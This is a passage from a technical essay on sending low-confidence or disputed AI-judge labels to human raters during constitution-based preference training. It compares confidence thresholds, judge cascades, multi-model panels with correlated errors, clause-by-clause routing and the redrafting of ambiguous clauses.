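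The judges in those experiments, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, are long out of date. *Trust or Escalate* is now mainly of interest as the origin of the method, and *SCOPE* is a current form of it. It uses the entropy averaged over both orders, and a different rule for the threshold. (Its judges, the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, date from 2024 too.) With an allowed error rate of 10 percent, the shares of labels accepted from its two smaller judges were:

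| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (mixed tests for reward models) | 59% | 89% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' choices between chat answers) | 43% | 47% |
| MT-Bench (chat answers) | 25% | 50% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safe and harmful answers) | 14% | 20% |
| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code) | 2% | 11% |

The largest judge, Llama-3.1-70B, reached 54 percent on MT-Bench and 58 percent on Chatbot Arena. A project using that judge with a 10 percent error limit would need to send close to half of its chat comparisons to people, about nine times what a 5 percent budget allows. If the project sends only the 5 percent on which the judge is least confident, the guarantee no longer applies.

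Llama-3.1-70B was right on 76.7 percent of MT-Bench overall and on 90.2 percent of the labels that the threshold accepted, so it must have been right on about 61 percent of the rest, which would go to human raters. The raters would have to be right more often than that for routing to improve accuracy.

*SCOPE* accepts more labels partly because its guarantee is weaker. Its rule requires the number of errors in the accepted part of the calibration set to be at least one below the allowed share. With 100 accepted labels and a 10 percent limit, it allows 9 errors, while the exact binomial bound at 90 percent confidence allows 5. However, the 10 percent limit is meant to hold only on average over many possible calibration sets. A project has just one, so its own error rate may be higher. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the error rate averaged about 9.5 percent, with a standard deviation of three to four percentage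 points across random splits of the data.

The proof for the average error also has a gap. It treats a new comparison as interchangeable with the calibration comparisons, although only the calibration comparisons helped to set the threshold. Suppose a judge guesses at random and its confidence carries no information, so half its labels are wrong at any threshold. In roughly one calibration set in a thousand, its ten most confident labels will all be right. That satisfies the rule, and the project then accepts labels of which half are wrong, although the theorem's limit is 10 percent. The case for *SCOPE* therefore rests on its experiments, in which the average error stayed at or below the limit on every benchmark.

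Badshah and colleagues also report that *SCOPE* accepts up to three times as many labels on MT-Bench as *Trust or Escalate*. That comparison isn't quite fair, because they gave the older method the coarse vote counts instead of averaged probabilities, and because the older method has the stronger guarantee.

Noise in the human labels affects the method more than a small calibration set does. Coverage with 200 calibration labels was close to coverage with 1,000. But *SCOPE* reports that flipping 10 percent of the calibration labels at random cut coverage for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench from 51 to 14 percent, and with 15 percent flipped the method accepted nothing. When the public disagrees about a nuanced clause, labels from single raters may therefore be too noisy to certify any threshold, even for a judge that always predicts the majority correctly.

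### What an overall guarantee leaves open about one clause

The guarantee covers all accepted comparisons taken together, but the judge may apply some clauses of a constitution well and others badly. Suppose a public constitution has 75 clauses that come up equally often. If the judge gets half of its labels under clause 23 wrong, those errors add only about 0.7 percentage points to the overall error rate, which can easily stay within a 10 percent limit.

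The calibration set is also too small to check each clause separately. Of 500 comparisons, six or seven would fall under clause 23. Even if the judge labelled all seven correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for that clause would be 28 percent. Certifying an error rate below 10 percent takes 22 accepted labels with no errors, or about 80 with four errors. At 80 per clause, all 75 clauses would need 6,000 accepted labels. If the judge is confident on only half of its comparisons, people would have to label about 12,000, more than the 9,100 that a 5 percent budget would allow for the 2022 data.

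In one experiment, *SCOPE* set thresholds on RewardBench, which is fairly easy for these judges, and applied them to the two chat datasets, which are harder. Error rates ran from 15 to 20 percent, above the 10 percent limit. Thresholds set on the chat datasets were stricter than necessary for RewardBench. Jung and colleagues had found that their guarantee still held when different models wrote the chat answers, so not every change is harmful, but a change in difficulty is. A nuanced clause is probably harder for the judge than the average of the other 74.

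### Asking a stronger model before a person

A comparison labeled with low confidence can go to another model before it goes to a person. Jung and colleagues tested cascades, sequences of judges in which each comparison starts with the cheapest model and moves up until a judge is confident enough. They calibrated each judge's threshold only on the comparisons that earlier judges were not confident enough to judge. To keep the overall guarantee, they divided the accepted chance of being misled equally among the judges.

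In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea during reinforcement learning. A fast reward model compares two answers and estimates how much they differ from its training data. If they differ enough, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 compares them instead. The team did not call on DeepSeek-R1 just because two answers had similar scores, since they expected a stronger judge to help little where human preferences are divided.

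On RewardBench, the reward model alone reached 87.3 percent accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 92.3 percent when it labelled every pair. Sending the most uncertain 9.2 percent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 89.2 percent, compared with 87.5 percent when the same number were sent at random. Sending 42.5 percent of pairs gave 91.6 percent, close to DeepSeek-R1's own accuracy. The effect on the trained assistants was smaller. On Arena-Hard, which is scored by another language model, the win rate was 28.1 percent without routing, 28.5 percent with random routing, and 29.8 percent with uncertainty routing, which sent about 18 percent of pairs.

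Xu and colleagues mention human annotators only as a possible next step. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, place a human expert at the end of their cascade. A small model answers a multiple-choice question, a larger one takes over if confidence in the first answer is low, and the expert takes over if the estimate of that confidence is too uncertain. They measure confidence by asking a model whether the answer is correct and taking the probability it assigns to "yes". They adjust this probability using 100 questions with known answers.

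Their results depended on which model did the checking. When the small model checked its own answers, the cascade was no more cost-effective than a simple mixture of the two models. When the larger model checked them, cost-effectiveness rose by 118 percent on easy school science questions and by 38 percent on harder ones. On medical questions, neither way of checking made a clear difference. A weak model's uncertainty may thus be a poor guide to its own mistakes. A stronger model can provide a better guide with modest computation, because checking an answer takes less computation than writing one.

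The expert in these experiments was simulated and always gave the reference answer. A later version for NeurIPS 2025, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, adds another set of general-knowledge questions and reports that the cascade beats single models in most cases. All of these questions have one correct answer. Real raters might miss it, and a comparison under clause 23 may not have one.

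Trying a stronger model first makes the most sense when the weaker judge lacks knowledge or can't follow a long argument, and little sense when the public disagrees. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) gives each model two confidence thresholds. An answer with confidence between the two goes to the next model, while an answer below both leaves the cascade immediately, skipping the stronger model. But a project would need some sign other than low confidence to skip the stronger model only where the public is split.

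A cascade also changes which comparisons reach the human raters. The stronger judge will already have settled many that were hard only for the weaker one. The rest probably contain a larger share of genuine disagreement, and the raters have to improve on the strongest judge in the cascade.

### Errors the judge is sure about

Every scheme so far that relies on a judge's own confidence misses the judge's confident mistakes. The wrong label stands, and neither a person nor a stronger model sees the comparison.

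Confident errors are common. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-14B gave its chosen label a probability of at least 0.9 in 95.3 percent of comparisons, and 23.1 percent of those labels were wrong. Per 1,000 comparisons, about 220 of the 248 errors were confident ones. Sending the other 47 comparisons to raters who never made a mistake would have corrected about 28 labels and raised accuracy from 75.2 to 78 percent. For the other three judges, between 18 and 25 percent of the labels above 0.9 were wrong.

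Averaging over both orders exposes the errors that depend on which answer comes first. It does not expose a preference for longer answers or for the judge's own style, because swapping the answers doesn't change their length or style. It also misses a consistent misreading of a clause. A judge that takes "balanced" in clause 23 to mean equal space for each side would choose answer A with high probability in either order and in every repeated sample. If most of the public reads the clause differently, the judge is wrong on a whole class of comparisons, and none of them would go to a person.

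Human raters find the judge's confident errors only if some of the comparisons they label were chosen without regard to its confidence. The calibration set is such a sample. It shows how common confident errors are overall, and a calibrated threshold accounts for that rate, but the set can't identify which other comparisons the judge gets confidently wrong.

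## Routing on disagreement among several judges

Routing on disagreement relies on the fact that when one judge is confidently wrong about a comparison, another may get it right. Several judges label each comparison. If they all agree, their label is kept, and if they split, the comparison goes to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building AI agents, gives the usual rule for three judges, which treats a unanimous vote as high confidence, a two-to-one vote as medium, and a three-way tie (A, B and "equal") as low.

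Routing on disagreement finds only the mistakes that judges don't share, so its value depends on how often they make the same mistake. Recent measurements show that this happens much more often than it would if the judges were independent.

### What a split can mean

A panel can consist of one model sampled several times, one model under several prompts, or different models.

When a panel consists of repeated samples from one judge, a split roughly measures that judge's probability. A judge that gives answer A a probability of 0.5 will split over five samples 94 percent of the time, and a judge at 0.95 will split 23 percent of the time. Such a panel has the same blind spot as the single judge, and how often it splits also depends on the sampling settings. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges score the same news summaries several times. Disagreement between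 runs was near zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran with its randomness turned off, and 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna.

When one model gives different labels under different prompts, the label depends on the wording, which may point to a fault in the clause. Some prompts assign the model a persona. If the judge picks A as a tenant and B as a landlord, it is predicting that these groups disagree, and neither label is necessarily wrong.

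Different models may disagree because they have learned different facts or interpret the clause differently, or because one is much weaker. In the last case, the stronger model's label would be enough, and paying a person adds little.

The evidence is mixed on whether two different models make less correlated errors than one model given two prompts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten judges by giving each of five small open models two prompts, one asking for the better answer and the other asking for a score for each answer. The correlation between errors was 0.08 lower within a model than between models on RewardBench, but 0.19 higher on another preference dataset.

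### Why nine judges can count as fewer than two

The hope that many judges will correct each other goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, but this argument fails when the voters' errors are correlated.

Count each judge's label as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose *k* judges have the same error rate, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k* times the variance for one judge. With *n* independent judges it would be 1/*n* times as large. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

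effective panel size = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. A tenth judge raises it to 1.82, and no number of judges can raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2.

The formula describes how much averaging stabilizes the error rate, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. For routing, the number of errors in unanimous votes matters more, because nobody checks those votes.

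Take five judges, each right on 80 percent of comparisons. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together on 0.2⁵ of comparisons, or about 0.03 percent. Now suppose that they share one wrong reading of a clause, which makes them all wrong on a tenth of comparisons, and that their remaining errors are independent. Each judge is still 80 percent accurate, but the panel behaves very differently:

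| | Independent errors | One shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Effective panel size | 5 | 1.8 |
| Unanimous votes | 33% of comparisons | 60% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 0.03% | 10% |
| 3–2 splits | 26% | 9% |
| Majority right in a 3–2 split | 80% | 89% |

The panel with the shared misreading agrees more often, which could easily pass for better judging. One in six of its unanimous labels is wrong. If a project spends a 5 percent human budget on 3–2 splits and the raters never err, accuracy rises by about 0.6 percentage points, while the ten points of shared error remain. (With real data the gain could be larger, since close votes tend to collect on hard comparisons, where the majority is less reliable than in this example.)

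A misreading that only some of the judges share is less of a problem for routing. If three of the five misread a clause, the majority is wrong, but the vote splits 3–2, so the comparison can go to a person. Hossain and colleagues found that errors confined to a subgroup can make majority votes worse and even lower the measured correlation. A project that looks only at the average correlation could miss these errors.

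### Error correlations in current models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, using the majority of the 100 human labels for each pair as the reference. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Using models from different developers helped little, since two models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated (0.44). The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. Changing the prompt wording and raising the temperature left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it from 2.2 to 1.9.

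Hossain and colleagues tested newer models on pairs of answers, which are closer to the comparisons used in training:

| Panel | Data | Error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | ChaosNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same nine (Kohli) | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
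| The same three (Hossain and colleagues) | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three flagship models from competing companies shared more of their errors than three models from Google did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 349 models on one leaderboard, had already found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Adding small open models lowers the average correlation because they mostly make errors that the other models don't. But many of the added disagreements will be on cases that the frontier models had right, and a routing scheme would send those to human raters too.

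Some of the correlation among frontier judges may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. Suppose each judge independently errs on 4 percent of comparisons, and 4 percent of the reference labels are also wrong. Each judge then scores about 92 percent, as the three flagship models did on RewardBench, and the judges' apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46, all of it due to the wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels to check the effect of wrong ones, and the correlation hardly changed. But they report that check for the ten small judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect.

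Kohli's result is harder to explain this way, because the effective size was still only 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

### Unanimous judges and divided people

If all the judges share a view that the public rejects, that view counts as an error under a public principle. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that, on 2,430 comparisons about community health, language models agreed with each other (κ = 0.445) far more than with people (κ = 0.128).

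A second judge may do little to reveal where the first one departs from human opinion. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports a test in which Llama-3.1 405B judged 537 cases where GPT-4o and a human assessor had disagreed about whether a passage supported a sentence. Llama mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with a κ of 0.60 or 0.46 depending on how the human had worked, and its κ with the human was negative. This doesn't prove the human right, but routing on disagreement between these two models would have left many of the disputed cases without human review.

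The closest parallel to clause 23 is *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which three examiners and 26 language models graded answers from the Thai bar exam. On three contested answers, one examiner gave scores of 1 to 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. The models did not split this way, and even the one closest to the strict examiner did not consistently score from 1 to 2. If models also fail to reproduce human disagreement over what counts as "balanced", a panel of them could vote unanimously for answer A in the rent-control comparison while a large minority of the public prefers B.

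Getting judges to agree more with each other does not necessarily make them agree more with human experts. When Han and Kim rewrote contested parts of a scoring guide, agreement among judges rose on one of three datasets, but the judges' agreement with human experts on that dataset did not detectably change.

### How many people a panel is worth

The effective size above compares a panel with independent judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compare a panel with human raters instead. They collected about 96,000 labels from 32 models by ten developers, covering 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI tasks. They then asked how many randomly chosen people it would take to estimate how the 100 human raters split as well as the panel's votes did.

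Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A, and the panel votes 90 to 10 for it. The squared gaps between the panel's vote shares and people's preferences add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. For a single random person, whose label puts everything on one answer, the expected sum is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, and for the average of *m* people it is 0.48/*m*. The panel is therefore about as accurate as the average of 0.48/0.18, or about 2.7, people. The study averages the errors over all items before dividing.

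By this measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. Adding an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these values only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A second measure, which reflects how varied the judges' errors are, gave 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5. Varied errors can produce more splits, but the vote shares may still be far from the public's. The ordinary effective size, based on agreement with the majority label, was about 2 on each task.

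Li, Yu and Li also tested a partly different panel of 32 judges on 1,000 online comments, each rated as toxic or not by at least 50 people. This panel was worth only 1.5 people. Judging whether a comment is toxic depends more on values than judging whether one sentence follows from another, so this is the task most like applying a public principle. But a single dataset with a different panel can't show that values caused the drop.

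It may be better to ask a judge directly how people would split. Lail's single judge did this on two of the same ChaosNLI tasks, and each prediction was worth about five human labels. Li, Yu and Li's 32 votes were worth 2.3 and 3.8 human labels on those tasks. The two estimates come from different methods, but both are expressed in equivalent human labels, and one prediction takes far less compute than 32 votes.

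A panel's makeup matters more than its size. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models that made different errors. Every model they removed was among the six most accurate, and every replacement ranked 15th or lower. The swaps raised the number of human raters the panel was worth by 11 to 33 percent, and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. On the toxicity task, five judges chosen this way were worth as many human raters as all 32. But Li, Yu and Li chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

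### Choosing judges or calibrating all of them

Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a project with a few hundred human labels should keep all its judges and use the labels to learn how much weight to give each one's vote, rather than use them to pick the best judges and drop the rest.

The method gives each judge a weight based on its accuracy on the labelled comparisons. A judge that was right 70 percent of the time gets a weight of about log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and one that was right half the time gets 0. A judge that was right only 30 percent of the time gets −0.85, so its vote counts for the other answer. The method combines the weighted votes into a probability, then calibrates it to fit the human labels.

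Li tested this on four benchmarks with 38 to 174 judges each. The score was log loss, which is low when the method gives the correct answer a high probability. On RewardBench 2, the full panel had a loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. On RewardBench, the full panel needed 75 human labels to reach a loss of 0.01, while the top five needed more than 300.

These losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures in the same paper. Each comparison on which a method favours the wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. The full panel's average loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench after calibration therefore implies that it was wrong on at most 2.3 percent of comparisons, compared with 26 percent before calibration. Calibration normally rescales a probability and may move the cut-off between the two answers, which should not correct so many errors. Possibly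 the data always recorded the better answer under the same code, and the calibration step learned to predict that code. The reported advantage needs an independent check before a project relies on it.

In theory, extra judges still cannot make the probabilities from an ideal calibration worse, because it could ignore useless votes. But a project with few labels must use them to estimate a weight for every judge. Selecting the best judges also gave higher accuracy before calibration, with the best three reaching 80.3 percent on JudgeBench and the full panel 73.9 percent.

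Other attempts to improve panels with human labels gained little. Kohli weighted the nine judges by accuracy, which raised the panel's score on the first ChaosNLI task from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human labels per dataset to choose among four ways of combining votes, and ended up with the plain majority on all eight fact-checking datasets.

Such weights, like an overall error guarantee, don't measure how well a judge applies any single clause. If all the judges misread clause 23 the same way, no set of positive weights will produce the right label, because no judge voted for it.

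### Panel splits or one judge's confidence

Panels are practical because votes are cheap and don't require access to a model's probabilities. Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 labels from five judges. At that price, five votes on each of the 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons of 2022 would cost about $1,700. Using judges from different vendors can also reveal a quirk that only one of them has, such as a preference for its own style.

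Splits among judges help locate errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those labels were wrong. On the other 681, the majority label was wrong 36.9 percent of the time. Sending every split to people would have caught about 90 percent of the panel's errors, but people would have had to label 68 percent of the items. Ranking items only by whether the judges split gives a ranking score of about 0.65, while Badshah and colleagues' best measure for a single judge scored 0.777 on chat answers. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and because ranking splits by how close they are would raise the panel's score.

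The main reason to add a second judge is to catch the first one's confident errors, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides more direct evidence on these. It took mistakes by JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a label and its probabilities, and checked whether three cheap language models from other vendors made the same ones. According to the summary in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the other models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A panel of these four would have agreed on most of those wrong labels and sent few of them to people.

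None of these studies tests both signals on the same comparisons with the same human budget. If a project can read its judge's probabilities, averaging them over both response orders is cheaper than running a five-judge panel and ranks comparisons more finely. The panel may produce more 3–2 splits than a 5 percent budget can cover, and the votes provide no way to rank those splits. Panels make more sense where the vendor hides the probabilities, or where a single judge is so overconfident that its probabilities barely vary. For splits that the budget can't cover, the best judge's label is often safer than the majority's. On RewardBench, Kohli's best judge was right 95.5 percent of the time and the panel 92.7 percent. However, identifying the best judge requires human labels.

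## Routing by the clause that applies

A judge that misapplies clause 23 may be confident in every wrong label, and the other judges on a panel may make the same mistake. Routing by confidence or disagreement may then miss those comparisons, but the project can route by clause instead. The 2022 recipe draws one clause per comparison, so the project always knows which clause produced a label. If it learns that the judge applies clause 23 badly, it can send the comparisons under that clause to human raters, however confident the judge is.

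### Measuring the judge clause by clause

A clause's difficulty is the share of comparisons under it on which the judge's label differs from the reference label. The most direct way to estimate it is to have people label a small random sample of comparisons for each clause and count the judge's errors.

Labeling 20 comparisons for each of 75 clauses takes 1,500 human labels, about a sixth of a 5 percent budget for the 2022 data. Twenty comparisons per clause are too few to certify an error rate, but enough to tell a clause with 10 percent errors from one with 50 percent. Some clauses will look bad by chance. If the judge's true error rate were 20 percent on every clause, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one of the 75 samples contained eight or more errors. A second sample for the clauses with the most errors would show which of them are really difficult.

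Raters must see the clause when they label. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines a principle's accuracy differently, as the share of comparisons on which it favours the answer that people preferred overall, counting only comparisons to which it applies. A clause about conciseness would score badly on this measure if people liked long answers, even if the judge applied it perfectly.

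A sample of this kind supports a crude routing rule: people label every comparison under the clauses where the judge is least accurate. If all clauses come up equally often, each accounts for about 2,400 comparisons, so the 7,600 labels left after sampling cover roughly three clauses. If the judge is right 60 percent of the time on those clauses and raters are right 80 percent of the time, the rule yields about 1,500 more correct labels, which raises overall accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The rule catches errors the judge made with confidence, but it also uses paid human labels on many comparisons that the judge already had right.

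### Sorting disagreement by clause

A project with no human labels yet can have several judges apply each clause and record how often they disagree. He et al. had five open models judge whether the answers in 1,000 real chats complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the chats. The highest disagreement rate was 94 percent, for a rule that an answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and protection against discrimination.

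That figure may have little to do with views on equality. Most chats don't touch on equality, so the models had to decide whether an answer about, say, a spreadsheet broke a rule that had no bearing on it. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies. The same problem arose with the public clauses of 2023, because the team used them on old prompts. Comparisons are near-ties when the rule doesn't apply, so a project should let its judges answer "does not apply" and count disagreements only on the remaining comparisons.

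Low disagreement between models can mislead too. The five models disagreed about the rule against torture in 24 percent of chats and about the rule on freedom of thought in 21 percent, which were among the lowest rates for any rule. In a separate test, He and colleagues had a single model read each rule according to 12 strategies from legal interpretation, such as reading it narrowly, reading it broadly, or giving words their ordinary meaning. In that test, the same two rules were among the five rules with the most disagreement. Their wording evidently allows several readings, and the five models may have agreed because they share a default one, which is the problem of correlated judges at the level of a clause.

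A project therefore cannot decide from the judges' votes alone which clauses people should take over, but it can use the votes to choose where to collect the first human labels. It could sample more heavily from clauses with high disagreement, and collect a few labels for the others in case the judges share a misreading.

The answers of models trained on a rulebook can also reveal faults in it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 12 models to hundreds of thousands of requests that set two values against each other. Five of the models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow its Model Spec. Three judges from different companies checked those five models' answers against the Spec. All five models failed the check on 9.7 percent of the requests where their answers differed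 most, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they answered alike. At least one of several very different answers should be acceptable, so when they all fail, the Spec may be at fault.

The judges agreed with each other on only 68 to 77 percent of the answers. In one dispute, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out both established theories made it inaccurate. A project could have the same dispute over clause 26, which is about grounding answers in facts. The verdict on another request, about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, depended on what "an objective point of view" means, much as verdicts under clause 23 do. The failure rates depend heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. If one judge's objection is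 enough to fail an answer, the 9.7 percent failure rate becomes 49.4 percent, and the study has no human verdicts to show which figure is closer to the truth.

### Disagreement over how clauses combine

A project can also keep the clauses fixed and change how it combines them. If it draws one clause at random for each comparison, the average label over many similar comparisons matches the share of clauses that favour each answer, as in a vote. When a judge gets the whole constitution at once, its label depends on how it weights the clauses. If the two methods often choose different answers, the constitution doesn't specify those weights.

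Clifford and colleagues measured this on three sets of human-labelled chat comparisons. A language model first proposed principles that would explain people's choices. It then voted on each comparison under each principle, for A, for B, or "not applicable". Finally, the team used different methods to turn up to 30 principles into one label, and checked the labels against people's choices on comparisons it had held back. It repeated the process with six models, and also tested an improved list of principles, which I describe below as refined. The percentages are averages over all models and datasets:

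| Method | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Agreement between the judge and the majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote chose different answers on more than a quarter of comparisons. This shows that the list of principles alone does not determine the labels, so an accuracy figure measures the list and the method together. Clifford and colleagues stress that the disagreement doesn't make either method wrong. They also suspect that the judge's early lead came partly from filling gaps in a weak list with its own preferences, since the lead nearly vanished once the principles improved.

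Judgments based on a single principle were also unstable. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they chose the same answer about 73 percent of the time. But one model chose the same answer across repeated runs only 80.5 percent of the time, so most of that instability appears even without a change of model.

Disagreement between methods is a weak way to find errors. The averages imply that the judge matched people's choices on about 57 percent of the comparisons where it and the majority vote differed, and on 67 percent of the rest. A rater who never errs would correct 43 of every 100 disputed labels, compared with 36 of every 100 chosen at random. With refined principles, the gap is somewhat wider (52 against 69 percent).

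The disputed comparisons are more useful for setting priorities between clauses, such as balance and brevity, because one ruling can settle many of them.

### Dividing 300 labels among three clauses

Suppose a project has 2,000 comparisons under three clauses and can pay for 300 human labels. The accuracy figures are invented:

| Clause | Comparisons | Judge right | Raters right | Net gain per label |
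|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (clear and concise) | 1,200 | 95% | 97% | 0.02 |
| 26 (grounded in facts) | 600 | 85% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 23 (balanced and objective) | 200 | 60% | 80% | 0.20 |

The last column is the raters' accuracy minus the judge's, or the expected number of labels that each human label puts right. If the project picks comparisons at random within each clause, three ways of dividing the budget give very different results:

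| Division | Clause 17 | Clause 26 | Clause 23 | Expected net corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100 | 100 | 100 | 29 |
| By frequency | 180 | 90 | 30 | 16 |
| By expected corrections | 0 | 100 | 200 | 47 |

The best division assigns human labels first to the clause with the highest gain per label, and moves to the next clause only when no comparisons remain for the first. A clause's frequency matters only because it limits how many labels the clause can use. Dividing labels by frequency does worst because it spends most of the money on the clause that the judge already applies well.

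The judge's error rate alone is a poor guide. If the public is split over clause 23, raters may match the majority view only 62 percent of the time, and the gain per label drops to 0.02. The best plan is then to put all 300 labels on clause 26, which yields 21 corrections. A project that still favoured clause 23 because of the judge's 40 percent error rate there would get 11.

Finding these rates uses part of the budget. A first round of 20 labels per clause lowers the total only from 47 to 46 if it identifies the right order, because those labels also correct errors. But one label per comparison doesn't show how often raters are wrong. Using three raters for each comparison in the first round takes 180 of the 300 labels before the project can choose where to send the rest, and the total falls to a little over 30, barely above the even split. For a budget this small, an even split is reasonable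 unless the project already has a good idea of which clause is difficult.

### Rewriting the clause

Rewording a clause can change the judge's label on every comparison under it, while a human label changes only one. If a clearer clause 23 raised the judge's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent on the clause's 2,400 comparisons, 480 more labels would be correct. Human raters with 80 percent accuracy would have to label all 2,400 to achieve the same gain.

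*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco does this for content moderation, where judges decide whether a conversation contains harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. Cisco replaces the usual one-paragraph definition of each category with a long document of rules, exceptions and worked examples (over 300 lines for harassment). Judges from different vendors apply the document to the same conversations. When they disagree, an AI agent finds the passage responsible and drafts a fix, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The judges then relabel the conversations to check that the fix worked and broke nothing else.

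On real chats, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47 conversations per 1,000 when they used a paragraph and 1.5 per 1,000 when they used the full document. Part of that improvement may come from a narrower category, because the document instructs judges to flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and judges agree easily when they should flag almost nothing.

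Even with more text, the three strongest models disagreed 191 times across the categories. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda checked, each model had relied on a different provision of the same document.

Agreement among judges is also a poor test of whether a text means what people intended. Judges would agree almost perfectly on a clause that asked for the shorter answer. Cisco's first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, and labels based on it missed 65 percent of the requests that human annotators considered harassment. Many of the missed requests were for invented, defamatory stories about named politicians. After several rounds of repair to the document, the labels still missed 48 percent.

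Piracy raises the question of who should define a category. Cisco's document lists it as a non-violent crime, but for about 100 requests similar to one for a free copy of a copyrighted film, three of four annotators did not flag the request. Berlin and Swanda say the annotators put intuition before the written rule, which is a fair reading for a company's own policy. Under a public principle, the same votes might be evidence that the drafters had misunderstood the public.

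### What a redraft can change

He and colleagues automated the rewriting. One model proposed new versions of a rule, and a judge interpreted each version using the 12 legal strategies. The method favoured versions on which the interpretations agreed. Disagreement on 5,000 new chats fell sharply for all five rules tested. For the torture rule, average entropy dropped from 0.265 to 0.027 bits.

The original torture rule required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning them. An answer on an unrelated topic, such as a soup recipe, plainly meets the new rule but arguably not the original. Much of the disagreement probably disappeared because the new rule demands less. Seven people checked whether the redrafts changed the rules' meaning. When the method relied on prompting alone, a majority found the meaning substantially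 intact for only one of the five rules. When one model was trained on all five rules, with a penalty for large edits, a majority found it intact for all five.

The same thing could happen to clause 23. Judges would agree more if it required either equal space for each side or space in proportion to the evidence. In the rent-control comparison, the first wording favours answer A and the second favours B, so whoever chooses between them settles a question that the public never voted on. Courts can use legislative records to work out what a law was for, but He and colleagues note that constitutional training has no equivalent. The 2023 exercise did leave a partial record in its statements and votes. Drafters should consult it, but the three statements behind clause 23 call for balance and objectivity without ranking them.

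The clause may have passed because it was vague. He et al. observe that ambiguous drafting helps legislators agree, because each can support the meaning they prefer. If one opinion group in the Polis exercise took "balanced" to mean equal time and the other took it to mean faithful to the evidence, both could vote for the same statement, and a precise version might have missed the cut-off. A redraft that chooses one meaning should therefore go back to a vote.

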